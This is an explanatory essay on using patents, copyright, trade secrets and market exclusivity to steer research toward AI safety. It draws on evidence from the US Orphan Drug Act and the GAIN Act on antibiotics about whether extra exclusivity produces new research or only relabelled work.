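# Intellectual property rules as a way to steer AI toward safety

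## How intellectual property rules can change which technologies get built

Differential technological development is the policy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Proposals for doing this mostly involve research funding and regulation, but intellectual property law is another possible tool. Patents, copyright and trade secret rules already affect who profits from an invention, who may copy it and who can read how it works, and companies consider this when choosing what to work on. For AI, the aim would be to make safety methods and defences against misuse more rewarding to develop, and dangerous capabilities less so.

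### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He argued that a ban probably won't stop a technology with large commercial potential from being built somewhere, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself and destroys the natural environment. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and potentially in what order. Bostrom therefore advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral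 drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Two decades later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea into a general proposal for research policy. Their model was climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies to curb the harm from existing ones. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the authors' own summary, sets risk-increasing technologies against three kinds that reduce risk:

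- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Anders Sandberg, in a separate chapter with the same main title, *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of permissive action links, the locks that from the 1960s made it harder to misuse a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it was. Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer fits here.
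- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, as replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals did.

The approach requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are "sometimes viable", a modest claim, and their proposal became more modest over time. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* proposed a "responsible innovation principle". By the December 2023 revision, this had become a "consideration", one way to generate options that then need a fuller assessment.

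The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) criticizes Bostrom's pessimism about bans in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, pointing out that door locks are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He thinks public opposition plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any direct legislative ban, by making them expensive to develop. He argues more broadly that commercial potential is far from intrinsic to a technology. Intellectual property rules alter that potential by changing how much money an invention can make, and for whom.

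The idea has since entered mainstream AI policy, mostly through cybersecurity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes AI tools that favour cyber defenders among its priorities. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, the think tank IAPS proposes giving defenders capable models first, an approach it calls "differential access", so they can find and fix flaws in critical government software. There are reasons to doubt that safety technologies will come first without deliberate effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that as AI takes over AI research, safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. An economic model described in the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* suggests that firms racing to build advanced AI may put speed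 ahead of safety.

### Four kinds of legal right

A patent is a right, usually for 20 years from filing, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The US government guide *What is a Patent* describes it as a grant "in exchange for public disclosure of the invention". According to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), a patentable invention must work, be new and non-obvious, and come with a clear description of how to make and use it. Laws of nature and abstract ideas do not qualify. The office publishes most applications about 18 months after filing, often well before deciding whether to grant them.

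A patent confers only a "right to exclude" others, as USPTO stresses in its guidance for owners, though people often mistake it for a permit to use the invention. The owner of a patent on a new explosive still needs any licences the law requires for handling explosives, and may also need permission from the owner of an earlier patent on one of its components. The right also applies only in the country that grants it, so an inventor who wants protection in ten countries has to obtain it in all ten. The US government may use any patented invention without permission, provided it compensates the owner.

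Copyright arises automatically when an author writes down or records an original work, and it covers computer programs as well as books and pictures. The owner controls copying, distribution and adaptation. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* gives the term as the author's life plus 70 years. For work that employees produce for an employer, the term is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter. The author has to supply only some originality and doesn't have to explain the work. But copyright covers expression, not ideas or methods. A company can use it to stop a rival from copying its training software, but not from reading about the method and writing its own program. Exceptions such as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's consent, narrow the right further.

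A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects from theft for as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) notes in its *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* that this can include records of failed experiments, since a competitor could use them to avoid repeating the work. Protection needs no registration and has no fixed end. Unlike a patent, however, it does not let the owner stop others from using the information if they discover it independently or buy the product and take it apart to see how it works, as WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. An independent discoverer may even patent it.

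Market exclusivity is a period during which a drug regulator will not approve certain competing products, and it is separate from any patent. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* lists the American terms as five years for a new chemical entity, three for certain new clinical investigations, and seven for a drug against a rare disease, under the Orphan Drug Act. A company earns exclusivity by getting a qualifying drug approved, and the period starts at approval. A patent's term starts at filing, so years of testing use up part of it, which is why the effective patent term is "frequently less than 20 years", according to the FDA's *Small business assistance* page on patent term restoration. A regulator can offer this kind of exclusivity only in a market where sellers need its approval.

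### How a rule could steer research

The most direct method is to raise the reward for one kind of invention, by protecting it for longer or by creating a new right to it. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, point to American biotechnology in the 1990s. Courts allowed patents on a broader range of biological compounds and processes. More private investment followed, as did more secrecy, because companies could now own what would earlier have counted as basic academic research. Calvin and Leung offer this as an illustration and do not measure how much of the investment the rulings caused. They think changes in the rules could have a similarly large effect on AI, and note that hardly anyone had studied the question.

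A government can also do the reverse and deny patents to a category of inventions it dislikes. It can do this through patent eligibility rules, which determine what kinds of subject matter can qualify for a patent before anyone considers novelty or obviousness. Legislatures have deliberately excluded some inventions, including atomic weapons. Courts have also narrowed eligibility for reasons unrelated to danger, as the US Supreme Court did for much software in its 2014 *Alice* decision.

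Patent and copyright holders can do some steering themselves by refusing permission to use their work or granting it on conditions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes that AI developers use licences to restrict what users may do with their software and models, and presents licensing as a tool they can use without waiting for new legislation. This control extends only as far as the underlying right, so a copyright licence on a program does not bind someone who writes a different program for the same purpose.

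Finally, intellectual property rules affect what gets published, because a patent application discloses how an invention works, while a trade secret keeps that hidden. Most of the benefit of a safety method comes from publishing it, since a technique that one company hides protects only that company's users. Publishing a dangerous method is harmful, because people everywhere can read the application, while the patent restrains them only in the countries that granted it. US law therefore allows the government, as Sandberg notes, to order secrecy for inventions whose disclosure would harm national security. A government that makes a class of inventions unpatentable lowers the reward for developing them, but it also gives inventors a reason to keep secret whatever they do find.

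### What extra years of protection are worth

How much can a longer term change? Suppose an invention earns its developer $100 million a year while protection lasts and nothing afterwards, because imitators then take the whole market. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and companies allow for this with a discount rate. At 8%, $100 million due in one year is worth $100 million ÷ 1.08, or about $92.6 million now. For *n* years of protection, the sum of all the payments comes to

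$100 million × (1 − 1.08⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.08.

| Years of protection | Value today | Added by the last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $399 million | $399 million |
| 10 | $671 million | $272 million |
| 15 | $856 million | $185 million |
| 20 | $982 million | $126 million |

Now suppose the invention costs $500 million to develop, all paid upfront. With five years of protection, the developer loses about $101 million and should not pursue the project. With ten years, it gains $171 million. A rule that adds five years only for this class of invention therefore makes the project worth pursuing. The government spends nothing from its budget, because customers fund the incentive through five more years of monopoly prices.

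The same five years are worth much less at the end of a long term. If the invention already has 15 years of protection, the extension adds about $126 million instead of $272 million. It adds nothing if a better product has replaced the invention by then, which could well happen in a field that moves as quickly as AI. Delay before the first sale also makes protection less valuable. If development takes ten years, a 20-year patent filed on the day work begins has only ten years left when sales start, and those ten years are worth about $311 million on the filing date.

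### Four questions about any such rule

**Does the legal right matter to profits in this field?** The example assumed that income falls to zero when protection ends. But that depends on appropriability, which is economists' term for how much of an invention's value its developer can capture, whether through legal rights, secrecy or being first. If secrecy and a head start would still bring in $80 million a year without the right, then years six to ten of protection add only $20 million each, and the present value of that protection drops from $272 million to about $54 million. AI may well be such a field. Calvin and Leung observed that investment in AI had grown massively while the patentability of its inventions remained uncertain, and concluded that patents were probably not necessary for innovation there.

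To favour protective inventions or disfavour dangerous ones, a patent office or court would have to tell them apart, often years before anybody uses them. Nielsen shows that informed people disagree sharply about this. A missile shield can block an attack, but a country behind one might also feel freer to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it would help against other risks, but Nielsen suspects few people would now class work on it as protective. Some cases are easy, such as fire-resistant building materials. Sandberg expects sorting to work best for technologies that act directly on the problem and worst for general-purpose ones, which is discouraging for AI. In cybersecurity, the categories overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that both defensive systems and attackers' tools rely on automated discovery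 of software flaws, and that overly broad restrictions could slow defenders down.

Once a category of invention carries a bonus, companies have a reason to describe existing projects as part of it. A developer that would have built a monitoring tool anyway can call it a safety invention and get the extra years of protection, and the public then pays more for the same research. A surge in applications containing the word "safety" would therefore be weak evidence that research had shifted. New products, clinical trials in medicine or the number of people who change what they work on would be better evidence, because they are harder to relabel. Relabelling also helps companies avoid a patent refusal if an attorney can describe the unwelcome invention as something else.

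Refusing to patent an invention removes a reward for developing it but doesn't stop anyone from using it, since a patent never gave permission to use an invention. The refusal will stop a developer who needed ten years of protection to recover $500 million. It will do little to stop one who can build the technology for $5 million, or who wants to use it rather than sell it, as an army or a criminal group might. In Sandberg's survey of past bans, the bans affected research and commercialisation more than the technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work in the open and businesses tend to avoid lawsuits. Technologies that people could develop cheaply and secretly tended to escape the bans. Refusing a patent is far milder than a ban and, unlike a ban, leaves everyone free to copy the invention. An owner who obtained the patent and licensed nobody could therefore hold the technology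 back more firmly than a patent office that refused the application, at least in the countries that granted the patent.

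## Orphan drugs: extra exclusivity for rare diseases

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers companies extra rewards, including seven years of market exclusivity, for developing drugs for rare diseases. Developing a drug has large fixed costs, which a company may never recover if few people have the disease. Congress therefore increased the reward for this category of invention. Economists have since had decades to study whether companies changed their research or only how they described it.

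### How the Act works

US regulators had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases by 1982 (Yin, 2006, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*). Companies sometimes left a promising drug undeveloped because they could not patent it or because the trials would cost too much relative to expected sales. Patient groups lobbied Congress to do something about these "orphan" drugs.

To get the rewards, a company first asks the FDA to designate its drug as an orphan. The request describes the drug and the disease, with evidence that fewer than 200,000 Americans have that disease. A company can also apply for a more common disease, but then it must show that it cannot reasonably expect US sales to cover its costs. Designation is separate from approval, and the company still has to prove in trials that the drug is safe and works. The rewards are:

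- Seven years of exclusivity, during which the FDA will not approve another company's version of the same drug for the same disease, unless the newcomer's version is clinically superior. A different drug for the disease can still enter. If the company wins approval for another rare disease, that use gets its own seven years.
- A tax credit on the cost of clinical trials. It was originally 50%, and Congress cut it to 25% in 2017. A company can claim it once it has the designation, before anyone knows whether the drug works.
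- Smaller forms of help: grants for trials, a waiver of the FDA's application fee and advice from its staff.

Congress first defined a rare disease as one so uncommon that a company could not expect to recover its costs. Companies barely responded, apparently because it was difficult and expensive to prove that a drug would be unprofitable. In 1984 Congress switched to a limit of 200,000 patients. The health department's inspector general later called this number "an arbitrary ceiling" based on estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis, as Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2019) note in *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*. The new rule was much easier to apply, but the number of patients is only a rough guide to whether a drug will make money.

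### What happened to research

Yin tested the Act's effect by counting new clinical trials from 1981 to 1994. He used a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that a patient organisation had published soon after the Act passed. The list hardly changed afterwards, so companies could not qualify for it by inventing new diseases. Throughout the period, 1,023 of the diseases had fewer than 200,000 American patients and 148 had more. Yin estimated the Act's effect by comparing the change in trials for the 1,023 with the change for the 148, which served as a similar group unaffected by the Act. This method is called difference-in-differences.

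Yin's yearly counts of new trials show how this works:

| | 1,023 rare diseases | 148 more common diseases |
|---|---|---|
| New trials per year, 1981–1983 | 11 | 19 |
| New trials per year, 1984–1994 | 72 | 70 |
| Growth | 6.4 times | 3.6 times |

Trials increased a great deal for both groups, so the Act should not get credit for the whole rise from 11 to 72. If trials for the rare diseases would otherwise have grown as fast as trials for the others, the Act multiplied them by 6.4 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.8. Yin's regression gives a slightly lower figure, an increase of 68%. Three years is a short baseline, though, and the estimate would be too high if companies moved money from the comparison diseases to the rare ones.

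A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Six diseases, including AIDS and multiple sclerosis, grew past 200,000 patients and lost their eligibility. New trials for them then fell by about 30% relative to rare diseases of similar size.

The Act raised the number of new trials for rare diseases by an estimated 182% in the first three years, but the effect was less than half as large in later years. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, trials roughly doubled and then the effect faded. For those with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, the effect was larger and shrank by only about 30%. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) describes this as a sustained increase in new trials for the more common rare diseases, but only a one-off increase in the stock of drugs for the rarest. Companies had probably tested drugs they had already discovered and shelved, then started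 few new projects.

This contrast between the two groups rests on little data. Only nine diseases on the list had between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, and the 2006 paper found no statistically significant difference between the groups. It is clearer that the Act left most rare diseases untouched, since only 226 of the 1,023 had even one new trial in the eleven years from 1984.

The later study *R&D and market size* (Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile, 2020) found the same unevenness over a much longer period. It matched the FDA's orphan designations from 1983 to 2016 to 5,132 rare diseases. A disease with fewer than one patient per million people received 0.03 designations a year on average, or about one every 33 years. A disease affecting between one and five people in 10,000 received 0.22, or about one every four and a half years. Research on the rarest diseases increased, but research on the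 more common ones increased far more, and the predicted gap between the two groups was 5.6 times as large in 2008–2016 as in 1983–1992.

Designations are an imperfect measure, since many designated drugs never reach patients, and the database lacked prevalence figures for half of the diseases. Still, most of the extra research on rare diseases went to those with larger markets, which is awkward for a law meant to help people whose diseases the market neglects.

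### Exclusivity compared with the tax credit

The value of exclusivity depends on how long the drug's patent has left, while the value of the tax credit depends on how much the company spends on trials. Suppose the $100-million-a-year invention from the earlier example is a drug with four years left on its patent when the FDA approves it. Seven years of exclusivity would add three years of protection, worth about $189 million at the time of approval. If the patent had eight years left, exclusivity would add nothing. A 25% credit on $100 million of trials is worth $25 million in either case, and the company keeps it even if the drug fails.

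If the disease is instead so rare that the drug would earn only $5 million a year, the three extra years are worth about $9.5 million, while the credit is still worth $25 million. The credit therefore helps relatively more when the market is smaller. It may still not be enough, because the company has to pay the other $75 million for the trials and will earn little from the drug.

Gamba and colleagues built this difference into a model of a company's decision. Apart from a term for each company's own circumstances, its expected profit is

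p(I) × M × n × (1 + z) − (1 − p(I) × γ) × I.

Here *I* is the amount the company invests and p(I) is its chance of obtaining a designation. *M* is the net revenue it expects per patient, allowing for the risk that the drug never reaches the market, and *n* is the number of patients. Exclusivity raises revenue by a proportion *z*, so its value grows directly with the number of patients. The credit pays a share γ of the investment. It is also worth somewhat more in larger markets, because companies invest more in them, but the link is less direct.

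They then simulated the two incentives with assumed values. Exclusivity that raised revenue by 20% produced as many extra designations in total as a subsidy covering 74.5% of costs. The subsidy created more designations per disease among the rarest diseases, while exclusivity mostly helped the most common of the rare diseases. The simulation shows which diseases each incentive favors, but the size of the effects depends on the assumed values.

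It is much harder to say whether the tax credit or exclusivity caused the increase that Yin measured. He attributed it to the tax credit and left exclusivity out of his model because most orphan drugs had patents, which offer broader protection. He probably dismissed exclusivity too quickly. Bagley and colleagues cite research showing that exclusivity outlasted every patent for half of the orphan drugs approved between 1985 and 1994, which covers most of the period he studied. For those drugs, exclusivity could have been worth a lot. It is safer to treat the 68% increase as the effect of the whole package of incentives.

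Exclusivity has probably become less important since then. It outlasted the patents for only 18% of orphan drugs approved between 2005 and 2014, although some of the newer patents may be too weak to keep competitors out. Many small markets also attract no competitors even when the law allows them, so exclusivity there is worth nothing to the company. Among drugs approved from 1985 to 2010, 27% of orphan drugs faced competition from generics, compared with 50% of other drugs.

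Congress introduced exclusivity and the tax credit together, so researchers cannot separate their effects with American data alone, as Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile (2019) acknowledge in an earlier version of their study. They used Europe as a partial test. The European Union's law of 2000 grants ten years of exclusivity but leaves tax credits to national governments, and only France and the Netherlands provided them. After the law took effect, the estimated probability that a disease would attract no research at all fell by 39 percentage points for the most common group of rare diseases and by less than ten points for the others.

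This fits the prediction that exclusivity favours larger markets, but it is far from proof. The European law also lowered fees and gave companies scientific advice. Every disease in the data qualified for the incentives, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

### Cheaper science and higher prices

Science was changing too. The FDA granted fewer than 100 orphan designations a year until 2003, when scientists completed the Human Genome Project. The number then climbed to 476 in 2017. The US exclusivity period and tax credit did not change during that rise, so they cannot explain it by themselves.

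Bagley and colleagues attribute much of it to better targeting. Companies can now use biomarkers, such as a gene variant or a protein in the blood, to select patients who are likely to respond to a drug. This can make trials smaller and less likely to fail. On average, orphan drug trials enrol about a third as many patients as other drug trials, although finding those patients can be expensive when a disease is extremely rare.

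Prices rose as well. In 2015, the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in the United States, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Vertex, the maker of the cystic fibrosis drug Kalydeco, reported $700 million in revenue from it in 2016, though cystic fibrosis affects only about 30,000 Americans and the drug treats only some of them. At such prices, a company may not need a special reward. Bagley and colleagues accept that fewer orphan drugs would exist without the Act, but they think the Act increasingly pays for drugs that companies would develop anyway.

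In 2017, Congress halved the tax credit but left exclusivity at seven years, which could help separate these causes. The comparison would not be clean, though, because the same law also lowered the corporate tax rate.

### Turning common diseases into rare ones

A company with a drug for a common disease can seek orphan status for treating only a group of patients small enough to qualify as rare. Yin calls this "balkanization". Once the FDA approves the drug, doctors may prescribe it to everyone else with the disease, although the company may not advertise those other uses. Yin's example is Spheramine, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. More than 200,000 Americans have Parkinson's, but Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained orphan status for Spheramine as a treatment for late-stage patients only.

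Dividing a disease this way can make medical sense, for instance if a drug only works in people with a particular mutation. To find out how often companies did it for the reward, Yin looked at which diseases they divided. Companies gain nothing extra by dividing a disease that is already rare, and their incentive is strongest for diseases just above the threshold. For very common diseases, a company loses more by being unable to advertise to most patients than it gains from the credit.

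The trials largely followed this pattern:

- After the Act, trials for qualifying subgroups rose by 462% for diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients, relative to more common diseases.
- When the six diseases mentioned above outgrew the threshold, trials for subgroups of their patients rose by 285%, while trials for the diseases as a whole fell.
- Doctors prescribed drugs for subgroups of common diseases far more often than the size of the approved groups would suggest.

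The timing also suggests that companies were responding to the reward. Trials for subgroups of common diseases increased almost immediately, from two in 1983 to ten in 1985. For subgroups of diseases that were already rare, there were at most four trials a year until 1990, when there were 14. Real subtypes take time to discover, so Yin attributes this later increase to better science. However, his direct comparison of common and rare diseases was inconclusive, with no statistically significant difference in how much the Act increased subdivision.

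In 2006, Yin estimated that at least 25% of the trials prompted by the Act were for subgroups of common diseases ("balkanization"). This included at least 10% that companies would have run anyway and relabelled. He revised the figures in the published article, *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (2009), which found that subgroup drugs made up half of the research response and that companies would have done 10% of this subgroup research without the Act. Relabelling was therefore about 5% of the response.

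That is a small share, but not all of the other 95% went where Congress intended. Nearly half of the response was new research on subdivisions of common diseases. Some of this research produced better-targeted treatments, but some went to drugs that could have sold to a large market anyway.

### Orphan status today

Yin's trial data end in 1994, and orphan drugs have since become a much larger part of the industry. In claims from a large American health insurer, they accounted for 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs in 1995–2005 and 20.6% in 2006–2016. In 2024, the FDA's drug centre approved 50 new medicines, 26 of which had orphan status.

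Genetics has also made it easier to divide diseases, especially cancers, into subtypes. Critics call it "salami slicing" when a company seeks approval for one subtype after another and collects seven years of exclusivity each time. The cancer drug Gleevec is approved for seven orphan uses. Of the 489 orphan drugs the FDA had approved by the end of 2017, 68 were already on sale for a common disease when they received their first orphan approval.

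These later approvals can still be useful if doctors learn something from the company's trials. Bagley and colleagues tested this with insurance claims for Humira, an arthritis drug that was then the best-selling medicine in the United States. If a trial provided valuable new evidence, doctors should have prescribed the drug more often for that disease after the approval. Prescriptions did not increase for juvenile arthritis or for Crohn's disease in children, perhaps because many doctors were already prescribing Humira for them. For hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, spending on Humira rose from $1.75 million in the year before approval to over $10 million in the year after. The company seems to have collected the reward both for useful research and for research that changed little.

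European regulators are stricter about what counts as an orphan drug. They require a significant benefit over existing treatments and are less willing to accept a group of cancer patients defined only by a biomarker. In *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, Martin and colleagues examined 814 orphan approvals that the FDA granted from 2011 to 2023. The European regulator authorised 29% of them as orphan drugs and another 38% without orphan status. Companies were evidently willing to seek European approval for that 38% without the extra exclusivity. But they could also count on American rewards, so this does not show that they would have developed the drugs with no incentive.

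Recent US changes have made orphan drugs more attractive in other ways. In 2025 Congress widened orphan drugs' exemption from price negotiations with Medicare, the public insurer for older people. A drug can now keep the exemption when it treats several rare diseases, which removes one reason not to seek a second orphan approval. In October 2026 the FDA presented a new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs. Jensen (2026), in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, reports an analyst's view that the plan may leave investors with less of a "guessing game". More predictable reviews help developers even if exclusivity and the tax credit stay the same.

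### New research or new labels?

The best evidence that the Act created research is the 68% increase in trials that Yin found. Relabelling cannot explain the increase, because he counted only trials for long-recognised diseases, not newly defined subgroups. Trials also fell when diseases lost their eligibility, which supports the same conclusion. However, some of the early increase came from testing drugs that companies had already discovered, so it overstates the Act's effect on basic discovery.

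More trials may not lead to more patients getting treatment. Matheny (2013), in *The economics of pharmaceutical development*, compared drug prescriptions for diseases on either side of the orphan threshold and found no significant jump. He suggests that the incentives may have raised prices, which would offset some of the benefit of more drugs. This is compatible with Yin's result, since a company can run a trial and then sell a drug that few people can afford.

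Evidence from its first decade does not fit the claim that the Act mainly rewarded relabelling. A better criticism today is that it rewards real research that would be profitable anyway. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but high prices and cheaper trials make it more likely than it was in 1983.

When a company applies, the FDA cannot know how widely the company hopes to sell the drug. An equivalent scheme for AI safety inventions would face a similar problem. Bagley and colleagues suggest that companies state their expected revenue when they apply, and that the government take back the tax credit if actual revenue is much higher. Japan already makes companies repay research subsidies for orphan drugs with annual sales above 100 million yen.

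Exclusivity is harder to take back. Generic drug makers need to know well in advance when they can enter a market, so ending protection early may not bring competition for some time. European law lets regulators shorten the ten years of exclusivity to six if a drug proves sufficiently profitable, but regulators had never done so when Bagley and colleagues wrote their review.

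## Antibiotics and cancer drugs: what the length of exclusivity does

Antibiotics and cancer drugs show the effect of exclusivity more clearly than orphan drugs, whose developers also received a tax credit. In 2012 the US Congress gave certain antibiotics and antifungals five extra years of exclusivity but no tax credit. Cancer drugs all get the same patent term, but clinical trials use up far more of it for some drugs than for others.

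### Five more years for antibiotics

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so medicine needs a continuing supply of new ones. By 2010, many large companies were leaving the field. Pfizer closed its main antibiotic research site in 2011. *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Kong and Zhao, 2025) quotes an executive who blamed a lack of scientific success, an unclear regulatory path and low returns. Of these three problems, longer exclusivity could help only with the low returns.

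The Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act of 2012 added five years of market exclusivity for antibacterial and antifungal drugs that treat serious or life-threatening infections. A new drug gets ten years instead of five, and a new version of an old drug can get eight instead of three. Antivirals and vaccines do not qualify. Longer exclusivity was the main change, but the Act also gives qualifying drugs a faster FDA review.

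As with orphan drugs, the extra years help only if the patent would run out first:

| Patent years left at approval | Protection before the Act | Protection under the Act | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A drug with ten or more years left on its patent gains nothing, as *The future of antibiotics* points out.

### What happened to antibiotic research

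Kong and Zhao used the same difference-in-differences method as Yin to compare antibiotics and antifungals with antivirals and vaccines from 2005 to 2019. Viral and bacterial infections often occur together, so demand for the two groups should change in similar ways. But the science is different, and 87% of the companies worked on only one group, so few could simply have moved researchers from antivirals to antibiotics.

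The data covered 1,473 drug candidates in the eligible group and 3,485 in the other. Kong and Zhao sorted the candidates by disease and ignored whether the FDA had granted the extra years, since better drugs were more likely to get them. They counted 2011 as the first year of the policy because companies had known about the bill since September 2010.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Strength of the evidence |
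|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | 47% increase | Statistically significant, with a rise from 2011 |
| Preclinical studies (before human trials) | 33% increase | In 2019 only; not significant for 2011–2019 as a whole |
| Phase 1 and 2 trials, US launches | No detectable change | Imprecise, because there were few of them |
| Phase 3 trials (large, late trials) | 85% increase | Significant only at the 10% level |

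The patent result is the firmest, but Kong and Zhao acknowledge that companies may have patented more of the ideas they already had. Zhao and Kong (2026), in a presentation with the same title, break the patents down by type. Product patents rose by about 12%, while patents on new uses, reformulations, combinations and processes rose by 26%. Patents on diagnostics rose by 48%, although the Act gives diagnostics no exclusivity. Companies might develop tests alongside new antibiotics, but something besides the Act, such as growing alarm about resistance, could also have increased patenting.

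The 85% figure is much less certain. Its standard error implies a 95% range from roughly no change to more than a tripling. But in a separate analysis of individual drugs, a drug's chance of advancing to phase 3 in a given year rose by 4.9 percentage points, almost doubling. Kong and Zhao describe the evidence on preclinical studies and phase 3 trials as only "suggestive" in another version of their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, and supply is elastic* (2025).

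Phase 3 trials increased within a year of the GAIN Act, too soon for new discoveries to have reached that stage, so companies had probably resumed work on drugs they had put aside, as they did in the first years of the Orphan Drug Act. Other companies found new uses or forms for existing drugs. Some European countries and Japan had approved an intravenous version of the antibiotic fosfomycin as early as the 1970s, but nobody had developed it for the United States. The startup Zavante began doing so in 2013, and its chief executive credited the Act.

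### Why drugs with older patents responded most

For drugs with patents between 10 and 20 years old, the yearly chance of advancing to phase 3 rose by 18.4 percentage points. If a drug's patent is 14 years old when the phase 3 trial begins, it may have only two or three years left by the time the FDA approves the drug. In that case, the Act doubles the drug's protection from five years to ten. A drug whose patent is four years old when phase 3 begins may still have 12 years of patent left at approval and gain nothing from the Act.

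Drugs with expired patents had as much to gain from longer exclusivity as any others, but they responded less. Kong and Zhao suggest this is because a drug that has not reached phase 3 within 20 years probably has something wrong with it, such as poor results in earlier trials, which seems plausible. A general boom in antibiotic research would not obviously favour drugs with ageing patents, so the effect of patent age is the best evidence that exclusivity itself made a difference.

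Timing also helps explain why the Act affected late trials more than early research. Darrow and Powers (2025), in *Antimicrobial Resistance*, criticise Congress for adding the five years at the end of existing exclusivity, when they are worth little to a company deciding whether to invest. In the earlier $100-million-a-year example, years six to ten of protection are worth $272 million at approval, but about $126 million ten years before, when a company might be starting trials. Since only 10–15% of drugs that enter trials win approval, the expected value falls to $13–19 million. A company about to start phase 3 has a shorter wait and better odds, so the extra years give it a stronger incentive.

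### Did the Act produce new kinds of antibiotics?

Jonathan Darrow and Aaron Kesselheim called the results of the Act "disappointing" in 2020, largely because few of the qualifying drugs attacked microbes in a new way. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Joins Chorus Of Concerns About Results Of GAIN Act* describes a similar FDA report to Congress. The agency had accepted 147 drugs as eligible, but none of the 12 antibacterials it had approved by then had a new mechanism of action.

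Congress also defined eligibility loosely. A drug does not have to work better than existing treatments to qualify, and Darrow and Powers note that 13 of the 15 new antibiotics approved from 2015 to 2019 did qualify. Most of them were probably in development before the Act, so the extra years rewarded companies for work they had already begun.

Kong and Zhao reply that counting new mechanisms is too narrow, because it leaves out useful combinations of drugs and new uses for old ones. They also found a larger increase in phase 3 trials for drugs with product patents, which they take as a sign of novelty. By contrast, *Incentivizing novelty in antibiotic development* (Majewska, 2022) found that the incentives raised success rates in clinical trials only for projects using known technologies. These findings may be compatible, since a company can patent a new compound that works much like older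 drugs.

Approvals up to 2019 could not settle the question, because clinical trials take 10 to 11 years on average and few projects that entered trials because of the Act would have finished by then. But Darrow and Powers found no first-in-class small-molecule antibacterial among the approvals from 2010 to 2023 either. The Act seems to have moved more existing candidates into late trials, but there is little sign so far that it led to new kinds of antibiotics. Zhao and Kong themselves say it is still unclear whether the Act has meaningfully improved the treatment of resistant infections.

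### Exclusivity without sales

The biotechnology company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic for complicated urinary tract infections but went bankrupt, as have other antibiotic developers. By 2019, Achaogen had earned less than $1 million from sales of the drug, according to a report that Darrow and Powers cite. Even if the drug had made $1 million in profit every year, five more years of exclusivity would have been worth only about $2.7 million at approval.

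Patients usually take an antibiotic for a short time, and doctors hold the newest ones in reserve to slow the spread of resistance. *The Next Frontier* puts peak sales of most antibiotics at $100–500 million a year, compared with more than $1 billion for a new cancer drug. *Mitigating inequitable access to appropriate antibiotics in low- and middle-income countries* estimates that a typical antibiotic project is worth about $43 million to its developer after costs and discounting. The figure for neurological and musculoskeletal drugs is between $720 million and $1.15 billion.

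Kong and Zhao's model shows why a longer term does little to close such a gap. A company develops a drug if the expected revenue, multiplied by the chance of approval, covers the cost. Extending exclusivity from five years to ten adds this much revenue, valued at approval:

Σ δᵗ × (r(t) − g), summed from t = 5 to t = 9.

Here *r(t)* is the drug's revenue in year *t* while it has exclusivity, *g* is the lower yearly revenue once generics arrive, and δ is the factor that discounts later years. If doctors hardly use the drug, *r(t)* is small and so is the whole sum, however long exclusivity lasts. The sum is also small if the market is too small to attract generics, as with some orphan drugs, because *r(t)* and *g* are then nearly equal.

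The model also predicts that the same five years would raise lifetime revenue by about 12% for anti-infective drugs, nearly 20% for cancer drugs and less than 4% for hormone-related drugs. An 85% rise in phase 3 trials would be a very strong response to 12% more revenue, which is another reason to suspect that the true rise was smaller, although drugs with old patents gained more than the average.

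The reason new antibiotics sell so poorly is also in dispute. If doctors are saving them for emergencies, society gets a benefit that sales do not reflect, as it does from an unused fire extinguisher. Darrow and Powers think doctors avoid many new antibiotics because companies have not shown that they work better than older, cheaper ones. They also doubt that money is the only obstacle to developing new ones. GlaxoSmithKline spent $100 million from 1995 to 2001 screening half a million potential antibiotics and found nothing useful.

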